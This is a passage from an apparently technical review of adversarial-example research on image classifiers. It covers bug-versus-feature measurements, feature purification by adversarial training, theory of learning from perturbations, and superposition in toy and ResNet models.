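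Engstrom and colleagues accepted both of Nakkiran's demonstrations. They had not meant to claim that every adversarial example exploits a useful feature, and they cited earlier proofs that overfitting alone can cause vulnerability. Their thesis was that fixing bugs will not make classifiers robust as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features. They also added his non-transferring dataset to their comparison of five architectures. It fell on the existing trend line, since its adversarial examples transferred little and classifiers learned little from them.

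### Measuring how often attacks exploit bugs

The exchange established that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but not how common each is. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this by checking whether a perturbation that fools one network also affects others. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same architecture and training procedure but different random starting weights. If $\tilde f$ is the average of the four networks' class probabilities, the score of an adversarial example $x'$ made from image $x$ is

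$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{D_{y,t}}.$$

$JS$ is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two lists of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ through their average $M = (P+Q)/2$. In its usual form,

$$JS(P,Q)^2 = \tfrac12 \sum_c P_c \log_2 \frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac12 \sum_c Q_c \log_2 \frac{Q_c}{M_c}.$$

It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The divisor $D_{y,t}$ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 1 therefore means the attack changed the ensemble's output about as much as replacing the image with one from the target class would. A score near 0 means the output hardly changed, which suggests a bug.

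Suppose the ensemble gives a photograph of a dog 95% "dog" and 5% "frog", and gives a typical frog 5% "dog" and 95% "frog". The distance between these outputs is about 0.84. If an attack lowers the ensemble's probability of "dog" for the photograph only to 90%, the distance between the outputs before and after the attack is about 0.08, and the score is about 0.10.

This measure assumes that networks with different starting weights learn nearly the same features. Earlier research found that such networks often have very similar decision boundaries, particularly convolutional networks such as ResNets. Crawford and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets, especially where performance varies a lot between training runs. They also think that bugs and features lie on a continuum.

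They checked the measure in two ways. One was the learning test, in which new networks learned almost nothing from the non-transferring examples. With permuted labels, networks trained on those examples reached 7.8% accuracy, compared with 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary ones.

The other check used data augmentation. Training had included random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, so the network should recognise genuine features despite such changes. At l-infinity 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept their target label after a random augmentation. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples did, and 85.7% reverted to the true class. The non-transferring perturbations evidently depend on a precise arrangement of pixels. But this comparison covers only the two extremes and uses twice the standard perturbation budget.

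### How the mix changes with the budget

Crawford and colleagues then scored successful targeted PGD attacks on several CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the percentage of these attacks that scored below 0.10. The third column is for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method explained below. A dash means they did not report that budget.

| Budget (l-infinity) | Standard | Sharpness-aware | Trained on robust set | Adversarially trained |
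|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | 40.3% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | – | 3.5% |

Against a standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest budget look like bugs, but almost none do at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a feature, and that PGD tends to reverse features once the budget is large enough. They found a similar decline on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

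These percentages measure only what PGD does, though, and a network may have many bugs that PGD does not use. At 8/255, only 0.2% of the attacks on the standard network had a low score, yet Nakkiran found non-transferring examples for 98.6% of images at the same budget. PGD keeps lowering the loss after the network's prediction has changed, so it may add features of the target class to a perturbation that already worked as a bug.

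Adversarial training made both kinds of attack harder at small budgets. But it did not eliminate bugs, since more than a third of the attacks that still succeeded at 8/255 had a low score.

### Removing bugs without changing the features

Sharpness-aware minimisation resembles adversarial training, except that it perturbs the weights and leaves the images alone:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|v\| \le r} L(\theta + v, x, y)\right].$$

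Sharpness-aware minimisation favours weights that can change slightly while the loss stays low. Networks trained this way are somewhat robust to very small perturbations. Yihao Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this is because the networks learn more robust features, but Crawford and colleagues found a different reason for the robustness.

At 1/255, the method raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. Multiplying the error rate under attack by the percentage of low scores gives a rough estimate of how often low-scoring attacks succeeded, which was on about 22% of test images for the standard network and 6% for the sharpness-aware one. Higher-scoring attacks succeeded on about 12% and 15%, respectively, so the entire improvement came from fewer bugs.

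They also estimated how large a perturbation must be to change the data features that a network uses. They perturbed images along the ensemble's gradients until the prediction of the network being tested changed. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 length of the perturbation was 0.38 for both the standard and the sharpness-aware network, and 1.61 for the adversarially trained one. On SVHN, it was 0.65 for the standard network, 0.59 for the sharpness-aware one and 1.03 for the adversarially trained one. Sharpness-aware training left the features about as fragile as standard training did, so the distinctive features of adversarially trained networks are unlikely to be a by-product of removing bugs.

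Plots of the loss around individual examples supported the same conclusion. Small random changes to a bug raised the loss for the target class steeply. Such changes to an ordinary adversarial example raised it about as gently as they raise the loss for the true class of an unaltered photograph.

### Why the robust set protects so little

Crawford and colleagues used the same measure to study the gap between adversarial training and training on the robust set.

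| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | l-infinity 3/255 | l-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, on robust set | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The fall from 61.6% to 2.0% is compatible with the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, because an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an l2 norm of up to 1.74, while theirs was at most 0.5. But it shows that almost all of the robustness disappears at a perturbation size that an adversarially trained network can withstand.

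Li and colleagues had taken the weakness of the robust set as a sign that some vulnerability comes from the model rather than the data. If bugs were responsible, successful attacks at 8/255 should mostly have low scores, but only 9.6% did. Most of these attacks therefore seem to exploit non-robust features, which the robust set was supposed to lack.

Crawford and colleagues also checked the network trained on the robust set by using it as a new filter. If it had learned robust features, matching its activations should have produced images that resembled the target. The images mostly still looked like their starting points, as with a standard network. This comparison relies on looking at examples, but it agrees with the scores.

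Their explanation is that robust features are built from many useful non-robust ones. Suppose a robust network recognises wheels by combining a broad outline with many fine edges, weighted so that no small perturbation can change its prediction. The filtered image, labelled "truck", contains both the outline and the edges. A new network trained with the standard loss can rely mainly on a few of the fine edges, because that loss does not reward the robust combination. The training objective therefore affects how the network combines the patterns available in the dataset.

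On this reading of the original experiment, the filter may have removed many features that the robust network did not use, but a new network could still break the remaining features into parts.

### Is transfer a fair sign of a feature in the data?

Crawford and colleagues' measure depends on treating transfer as evidence about the data. The forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives a good reason to do so. Different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong class, which would be unlikely if each network's errors came from its own quirks. In Nakkiran's tests, ordinary PGD examples made a new network predict the intended class 52.1% or 82.5% of the time, depending on the norm.

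However, networks can share more than their data. The four networks in each ensemble had the same architecture, augmentations and objective as the attacked network. A quirk that this training procedure always produces would transfer and score highly even if it corresponded to nothing in the photographs. Separately trained networks might also arrange their internal directions similarly, which would give them similar weaknesses.

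A low score can also be misleading, because CIFAR-10 may contain more predictive patterns than any one network learns. If the attacked network had learned a faint texture that the other four missed, reversing it would barely affect the ensemble. The attack would then look like a bug even though the texture did predict the class.

Li and colleagues' results illustrate the dependence on the ensemble. On the same photographs, a perturbation that transfers between supervised networks but not to contrastive ones would count as a feature with a supervised ensemble and as a bug with a contrastive ensemble.

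Training a new network on the relabelled examples is a more direct test, because the network is then tested on unaltered photographs. A quirk shared by every ResNet would not help to classify photographs that do not contain it. Transfer and learning agreed in the extreme cases tried by Nakkiran and by Crawford and colleagues, but neither study trained networks on examples grouped by score, which would show whether networks also learn an intermediate amount from perturbations with intermediate scores. Until someone does this, the score is more convincing for comparing networks trained under similar conditions than for deciding whether a particular perturbation contains a feature of the data.

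## How adversarial training removes dense mixtures from a network's weights

Crawford and colleagues suggested that the training objective affects how a network combines the patterns in its data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) had earlier proved a related result for a two-layer network in *Feature Purification*. In their model, standard training already finds the robust features but adds a faint mixture of all the other features to each one. Adversarial training mostly removes these mixtures.

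### Images as sparse sums of patterns

Allen-Zhu and Li generate each input as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j M_j + \xi.$$

The $M_j$ are $d$ orthonormal directions, each representing one pattern, such as an edge. $z_j$ is the amount of pattern $j$ in the input, and $\xi$ is noise. Each input contains only about $k$ of the $d$ patterns, with $k$ smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. This is called sparse coding, a common model of natural images. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$, where the weights $w^\star_j$ all have a similar size.

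The network has one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x - b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-w_i \cdot x - b)\big], \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(u, 0).$$

Each neuron outputs zero unless $w_i \cdot x$ is larger than the threshold $b$ or smaller than $-b$.

The threshold makes robustness possible. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, an input contains ten of them with values of $+1$ or $-1$, and every $w^\star_j$ is 1. The correct score is the sum of ten random signs, typically about 3.2 in size. An attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can shift all 10,000 values by 0.005 towards the wrong class. A linear classifier adds up these shifts, so its score moves by 50. In a network with a threshold and one neuron per pattern, the 9,990 neurons for absent patterns stay at zero, and the score moves by only 0.05. Even if the attacker used the whole budget on the ten patterns that are present,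 the score would move by only about 1.6.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version of this. For inputs whose patterns have a combined length of about 1, perturbations of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ defeat every linear classifier, while a suitable thresholded sum withstands any perturbation much smaller than $1/\sqrt{k}$. For l-infinity attacks, they also proved that constant-degree polynomials do little better than guessing at a perturbation size that an adversarially trained network can withstand. This supports Nakkiran's argument that robustness can require a more complex classifier than accuracy does.

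### What standard training leaves in each neuron

At the random start, some neurons happen to align slightly better with one pattern than with the others. Training amplifies this advantage until that pattern dominates the neuron. Apart from an overall scale, the weights of such a neuron end up as

$$w_i \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right) \sum_{j' \neq j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'},$$

where $\Theta(k/d)$ stands for a number of order $k/d$. The first term is the neuron's main pattern, and the sum is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

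Gradient descent produces the mixture as it updates the weights. A neuron for pattern $j$ responds mainly to inputs that contain $j$, and each update adds or subtracts a small multiple of those inputs from its weights, depending on the label. All of these inputs contain pattern $j$, but only a fraction of about $k/d$ contain any other given pattern, so each other pattern accumulates about $k/d$ times as much weight as $j$. These contributions don't cancel out because each pattern is correlated with the label. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixtures form even if every neuron starts as a single pattern.

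A dense mixture barely affects the network's response to natural inputs. For example, a mixture with weight 0.01 on each of 10,000 orthonormal directions has length $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2} = 1$. An input containing ten patterns with random signs changes the mixture's response by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.03$. A perturbation of length 0.5 in the mixture's direction changes it by 0.5, although the perturbation is less than a sixth as long as the input.

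All the neurons have nearly the same mixture, so these changes add up. In the example, the ten neurons for the patterns that are present each shift by about 0.5, for a total of about 5. This is more than the typical score of 3.2, and a hundred times the shift in the network without mixtures. The example exaggerates the size of the mixture, which in the theorem is much shorter than the main pattern. The theorem's result also concerns the limit of very large $d$.

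Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, in that limit, standard training gives almost perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs and almost zero robust accuracy. This holds even with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights, so overfitting does not explain the vulnerability here, although it did in Nakkiran's black and white squares. The attack also transfers between separately trained networks, because its direction, $\sum_j w^\star_j M_j$, depends on the data and not on the random starting weights.

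This direction also fits the definition of a useful non-robust feature. An input's projection onto it is $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$ plus noise, which correlates with the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. In this model, the attacker therefore changes the same feature under both the mixture account and that of Ilyas and colleagues. But Ilyas and colleagues argued that standard networks use non-robust features because these features improve accuracy. Here the mixture contributes almost nothing to accuracy, and it persists because nothing in standard training removes it.

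### What adversarial training removes

Allen-Zhu and Li start adversarial training from the weights that standard training produced. On the perturbed training inputs, the dense mixtures in these weights push the network's output strongly toward the wrong class, so gradient descent shrinks the mixtures.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the adversarially trained network has almost perfect robust accuracy against every l2 perturbation within the training budget, even if training used only a one-step attack. Adversarial training hardly changes the weights, since the sum of their squared changes is a vanishing fraction of their total squared size. In this model, it removes the dense mixtures from existing features, rather than learning new robust features or discarding whole ones, so they call the process feature purification.

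Purification could also explain why robust gradients differ from image to image, which the Gaussian problem could not explain. The input gradient of this network is the sum of the weights of its active neurons. In the example, the ten main patterns add up to a vector of length 3.2, while ten copies of the mixture add up to one of length 10. The mixture therefore dominates the gradient and makes it look similar for every input. Once the mixtures are gone, the gradient contains only patterns that are present in the input.

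Allen-Zhu and Li gave a similar explanation for why changing an image to increase the response of a single neuron deep inside a network produced recognisable shapes only if the network was robust. Engstrom and colleagues had found much the same for the penultimate layer.

### Tests on CIFAR-10

If adversarial training only purifies features, each neuron's weights should point in nearly the same direction before and after. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this with the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights. They expected a cosine of about 0.8 or more for most neurons, and 0.2 or less between either set and the random starting weights. They reported that AlexNet (an early image network) and ResNet-34 followed this pattern.

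The result of this test depends partly on when training stops. Adversarial training ended as soon as accuracy matched that of an earlier robust network, because with longer training individual neurons could change much more and even swap roles. Weights that are trained only briefly will naturally stay similar to their starting values. However, a standard network seems to be a reasonable starting point for a robust one. A ResNet-34 adversarially trained at l-infinity 8/255 reached 46.0% robust accuracy from standard weights and 45.7% from random ones.

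Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether perturbations against standard networks are dense. They tried to rebuild images and perturbations as weighted sums of a robust network's first-layer features, using as few features as possible. Images needed few features, on average about 4% of those available in AlexNet. Perturbations made against standard networks needed more features than perturbations made against robust networks.

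The standard networks' perturbations lay almost entirely within the span of the robust features, so those features could rebuild them almost completely. But perturbations against robust networks already look like parts of images, and images can be represented with only a few of these features. The comparison therefore confirms a known difference in another form and does not directly show that the dense perturbations come from mixtures in the weights.

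### When standard training misses the robust feature

Adversarial training may have to do more than remove dense mixtures from the weights. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyzes a model in which standard training hardly learns the robust features at all. Yuanzhi Li co-wrote both papers, but they make different assumptions about the data.

Each input in the newer model consists of many patches, like small regions of a photograph. Every class has one robust and one non-robust feature, and each patch contains one of them plus noise. The robust feature, like a cat's ears, is strong but appears in few patches, while the non-robust feature, like a faint texture, is weak but appears in many. An attacker limited to small perturbations can erase the weak feature but not the strong one.

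The network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the results. Early in training, how fast it learns a feature depends on the sum of the cubes of that feature's strengths across the patches. In a simulation, Li and Li used one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the network learns the non-robust feature faster. Once it can classify the training data with that feature, the loss is close to zero, and further training does little to teach it the robust one.

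Adversarial training begins much the same way. But the simulated attacker has a budget of 1.2, which is enough to cancel the weak feature once the network has learned it. The strong feature keeps a strength of at least 0.8 under attack, so the network continues to learn it. For about the first 150 epochs, the simulated network had perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs and no robust accuracy, but then robust accuracy began to rise. Li and Li proved that both kinds of training behave this way when the input has enough dimensions.

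This assumption is hard to satisfy because the patch strengths are cubed. If a robust patch is ten times as strong as a non-robust one, the data must contain well over 1,000 non-robust patches for every robust one.

To test the theory on real images, Li and Li built two altered versions of each dataset, one by matching the activations of a standard network and the other by matching those of a robust network, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They then measured how well other networks classified the altered images.

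| Dataset | Training | Accuracy on non-robust version | Accuracy on robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN | Standard | 73.91% | 65.38% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 35.50% | 77.04% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the non-robust version by about 81 percentage points but raised it on the robust version by only 7. This looks more like removing features than learning new ones. The standard network's 61% accuracy on the robust version also conflicts with the idea that standard training hardly learns robust features. On MNIST, however, adversarial training raised accuracy on the robust version by 25 points. Neither explanation fits all three datasets well.

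Li and Li also used the two kinds of activations to make attacks. They altered photographs of dogs, within an l-infinity limit of 8/255, to match a cat's activations in a reference network, then tested them on a different network. A standard network labelled 80.36% of the altered dogs "cat" when the reference network was standard, but only 9.58% when it was robust. The robust reference worked better against an adversarially trained network, which labelled 26.00% of the dogs "cat", compared with 15.16% for the standard reference.

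### Are fragile features parts of visible ones?

Li and Li give the robust and non-robust features separate directions and patches. In photographs, the two may be harder to separate. The texture of a dog's nose is easy to alter, but it is also part of the dog's face. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call the two kinds of feature entangled and argue that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, meaningful patterns.

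The researchers trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, which should teach mainly non-robust features. They then tested the networks on correctly labelled images filtered through a robust network, so that only the patterns used by that robust network should indicate the class. If non-robust features were independent of robust ones, the filter would have scrambled them. A network trained with random labels should then do no better than guessing, apart from leakage, and one trained with permuted labels should do worse than guessing.

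The ranges in the table cover four filters, trained with l2 budgets from 1/16 to 1. ImageNet-9 is a reduced version of ImageNet with nine animal classes.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 (chance 10%) | ImageNet-9 (chance 11.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4% to 23.4% | 24.3% to 31.4% |
| Permuted | 11.1% to 14.3% | 21.8% to 24.4% |

The permuted-label results matter most because leakage cannot explain them. The networks reached about twice chance accuracy on ImageNet-9 but were barely above chance on CIFAR-10, although visible shapes alone would be expected to give a below-chance result. The permuted-label CIFAR-10 network was also fairly weak, with 21.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, about half of what Ilyas and colleagues reported. The evidence for entanglement is therefore clear on ImageNet-9 and slight on CIFAR-10, and it does not rule out fragile patterns unrelated to visible objects.

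Springer and colleagues also found that different networks share mildly robust features more than fragile ones. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of test images that had been filtered through another standard network, but 79.9% of those filtered through a network trained at a budget of 1/16. Targeted adversarial examples made against standard networks rarely worked on other architectures, while those made against slightly robust networks worked much more often. If transfer depended only on fragile dataset artifacts, making the source network more robust should not have helped.

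### Why relabelled images can teach the correct classes

Dense mixtures may explain the experiments with relabelled images. In the sparse-coding model, a perturbation towards a class contains a small amount of every pattern that supports that class. It looks like noise because it mixes so many patterns, but a new network could learn the class from it. Allen-Zhu and Li conjectured that adding dense mixtures to the training data would resemble the method of Ilyas and colleagues, but they did not prove it.

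Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a related result for two classes. Their network has one trainable hidden layer, fixed output weights and a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. They train it with infinitely small gradient steps for an unlimited time. The $N$ training inputs must also be nearly orthogonal:

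$$\max_{n \ne m} |x_n \cdot x_m| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^3 R_{\min}^4}{3N R_{\max}^2},$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest inputs.

Under these conditions, an earlier theorem shows that the network classifies an input $z$ by the sign of a linear function,

$$g(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n\, x_n \cdot z,$$

with positive weights $\lambda_n$. The strongest l2 perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ towards a target label $t$ is therefore

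$$\eta = \varepsilon\, t\, \frac{s}{\|s\|}, \qquad s = \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n.$$

This is a faint weighted sum of training images, with those from the target class added and those from the other class subtracted, though it may look like noise.

Kumano and colleagues then train a second network on the perturbed images with their target labels $t_n$. If these images also satisfy a near-orthogonality condition, which limits $\varepsilon$, the second network classifies by the sign of

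$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\, x_n \cdot z}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \varepsilon\, \frac{g(z)}{\|s\|},$$

where the $\lambda'_n$ are its own positive weights. The first term comes from the original images with their unreliable labels. The second comes from the perturbations and always favours the first network's prediction.

If the target labels are random, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. For a test image weakly correlated with all the training images, the first term is at most of order $d/N$ and the second is of order $d/\sqrt{N}$, so with enough images the perturbations determine the prediction. Kumano and colleagues proved that as $N$ and $d$ grow, the two networks agree with probability at least 99.99%, except on test images that strongly resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest. The proof also assumes that the contributions to $g(z)$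 do not mostly cancel. Adding the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs makes this assumption unnecessary and prevents the background images from leaking information about the classes.

This model partly supports both explanations of the relabelled images. The second network copies the first network's decision rule, as Wallace argued. But that rule is a weighted sum of training images, so the second network also learns real differences between the classes, as Engstrom and colleagues argued. These can be ordinary differences made very faint, rather than a separate set of patterns that people cannot see. Kumano and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the information in a perturbation is robust or non-robust.

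The theorem covers random labels. Permuted labels, which give stronger evidence, are harder to explain. With two classes, permuting the labels means reversing all of them. Suppose the training inputs are exactly orthogonal and have the same length $R$, and all the weights are equal. The second network's score is then

$$\left(-\frac{1}{N} + \frac{\varepsilon}{R\sqrt{N}}\right) s \cdot z,$$

up to a positive factor, so it classifies correctly only if $\varepsilon > R/\sqrt{N}$. But the near-orthogonality condition always requires a smaller $\varepsilon$. Kumano and colleagues discuss reversed labels only with an extra assumption, which they base on experiments, that standard networks concentrate on non-robust features.

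The orthogonality condition also excludes CIFAR-10, the dataset that the theorem is meant to help explain. With 50,000 training images, the condition requires the cosine between any two images to be below 1/150,000. But CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 dimensions, so some pair among 50,000 of them must have a cosine of at least about 0.017 in absolute value. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, drops this condition and proves a similar result for any data distribution, provided that the network is wide.

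### From two layers to deep networks

All these proofs concern networks with one hidden layer. Allen-Zhu and Li also fix the output weights and raise the thresholds by hand during training, and Li and Li analyse only a one-step attack. In a deep network, each layer works with patterns that earlier layers built, so mixtures could form at every layer.

Allen-Zhu and Li froze the layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-34 before a chosen point, reset the later layers to random weights and retrained them in the standard way. Robust accuracy was 0%, even though the early layers were still robust. Adversarially training the later layers restored robustness and made pictures of their neurons clearer, at depths from the 9th to the 29th layer. Standard training can therefore make later layers vulnerable again, although this experiment doesn't show that dense mixtures are the cause.

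The results also depend on the data. Allen-Zhu and Li note that for some simple data, such as well-behaved mixtures of Gaussians with linear labels, standard training already gives the best possible robustness. Because natural images have more structure than their model allows, they expect the dense mixtures in real networks to have more structure too.

In the sparse-coding model, removing the mixtures leaves accuracy on unaltered inputs almost perfect, but real networks lose accuracy when they are adversarially trained. When Allen-Zhu and Li adversarially trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, starting from standard weights, its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.9% to 83.9% with l-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, and to 73.7% with perturbations of up to 8/255. Adversarial training of real networks therefore seems to remove, or fail to keep, some patterns that help to classify unaltered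 images.

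## Superposition: features that share directions inside the network

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, features become mixed because of the way gradient descent updates the weights. Features can also overlap because a layer has too few dimensions to keep them apart. A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. Superposition uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than the layer has dimensions. This causes interference, where an active feature makes the features it overlaps with look slightly active too.

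### Why a network packs sparse features together

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which stands for one feature. The network compresses them into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

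The column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss then behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i \left(1 - \|W_i\|^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j \left(W_j \cdot W_i\right)^2.$$

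The first sum penalizes leaving features out, and the second penalizes interference. The best solution gives the $m$ most important features mutually perpendicular directions and drops the rest.

The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with $W = (1, -1)$. If only the first is active, with value 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and $W^\top h = (0.8, -0.8)$. The ReLU turns this into $(0.8, 0)$, which matches the input exactly. The network makes a mistake only when both features are active. For example, values of 0.8 and 0.5 give $h = 0.3$ and an output of $(0.3, 0)$. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the other, both are active on 1% of inputs. Giving the dimension to one feature alone would lose the other on 10% of inputs. A negative bias $b$ can also cancel small amounts of positive interference.

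The number of features a network can pack into a given number of dimensions therefore depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, the network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

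### How small overlaps add up under attack

Before the bias and the ReLU, the network computes each output as a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights for the first output are the first row of $W^\top W$. Without superposition, this row is $(1, 0, 0, 0, \dots)$. With superposition, it looks more like

$$(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, \dots),$$

where each $\epsilon$ is an overlap with another feature. An attacker can change the first output without touching the first feature, by making small changes to all the others.

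For example, suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps with each of 400 other features by $+0.05$ or $-0.05$. In an ordinary image, perhaps ten of these features are active with a strength of 1. Their effects partly cancel and typically change the wheel reading by about $0.05 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.16$, which a negative bias can suppress. An attacker who changes all 400 features by only 0.05, giving each change the same sign as that feature's overlap, raises the wheel reading by $400 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 1$, as much as an actual wheel would.

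How much interference matters depends on how one measures the perturbation. The attack just described has an l2 length of 1, and changing only the wheel feature by 1 would also change the reading by 1. The best l2 attack of that length combines the two and changes the reading by $\sqrt{1 + 400 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1.41$, so interference doubles the squared error that an l2 attack can cause. But if the attacker may change each feature by at most 0.05, interference raises the largest possible change in the wheel reading from 0.05 to 1.05.

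Elhage and colleagues tested their networks with l2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Ordinary gradient attacks worked badly because the ReLU outputs were zero about 99% of the time for very sparse inputs, so the team derived the best attack on each feature directly from $W^\top W$. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2/m$. Here $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions, which roughly counts the represented features because each has a length of about 1 and dropped features have a length of about 0.

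Even with unlimited training examples, the network does better on average by packing sparse features together, so the overlaps do not come from too little data. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks, because there were already other good explanations.

The row $(1, \epsilon, -\epsilon, \dots)$ is also the input gradient of the first output whenever that output is active. Without superposition, this gradient would show only the first feature, but superposition adds unrelated ones. This may explain why a standard network's gradients look noisy and why removing interference might make them clearer. However, the toy network's inputs are already separate features, whereas a photograph consists of pixels. Even without interference, a network's gradients would be recognisable only if its features were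 ones that people recognise.

### Changing superposition and robustness in toy networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition affects adversarial robustness and vice versa. They used the same kind of network, with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions.

They first varied superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity, with features active between 10% and 100% of the time. They attacked each network by adding a little noise to the input and taking one gradient step. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

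They then trained new networks on an equal mix of unaltered and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension than the standard ones and were less vulnerable to attack. In the networks they compared in detail, adversarial training roughly halved the average overlap between features. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried something similar and also reduced superposition, but they needed attacks 80% as long as the input to eliminate it.

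Sparsity is an imperfect way to control superposition because it also changes the inputs used to measure robustness. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and give an attacker fewer gradients to follow. The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing networks trained on equally sparse data. However, adversarial training could also improve robustness in other ways, so this comparison cannot show that the drop in superposition caused the improvement. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their total.

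### Looking for superposition in ResNet-18

In a real network, nobody knows the true list of features, so one cannot simply count them. Researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, h + b), \qquad h' = W_{dec}\, z.$$

The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary, and each number in $z$ measures how strongly one column is active. Training minimises $\|h - h'\|^2$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero, either by penalising the sum of its numbers or by allowing only the $k$ largest to be non-zero.

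Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders with 8, 16 or 32 active entries on ImageNet ResNet-18s from Salman and colleagues, one standard and three adversarially trained with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. For a given number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis inferred that adversarial training had reduced superposition, since a layer with more overlapping features should be harder to reconstruct from a few of them. They could not test whether changing superposition affects robustness because they had no way to change it in a real network.

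At least one change to the network other than less superposition could lower the autoencoder's loss, although they write that they could think of none. If adversarial training made the activations vary along only eight dimensions, an autoencoder with eight active entries could rebuild them perfectly by storing each of the eight axes in both directions. This would work however many features the network had squeezed into those dimensions, and however much they overlapped. A lower loss therefore shows that the activations are simpler to describe, but superposition could have either decreased or increased.

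Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used autoencoders differently and reached a different conclusion. They calculated each dictionary entry's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs, then an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Four entries with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one entry has 70% of the total and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons. In toy networks, it correlated well with the known answer ($r = 0.94$).

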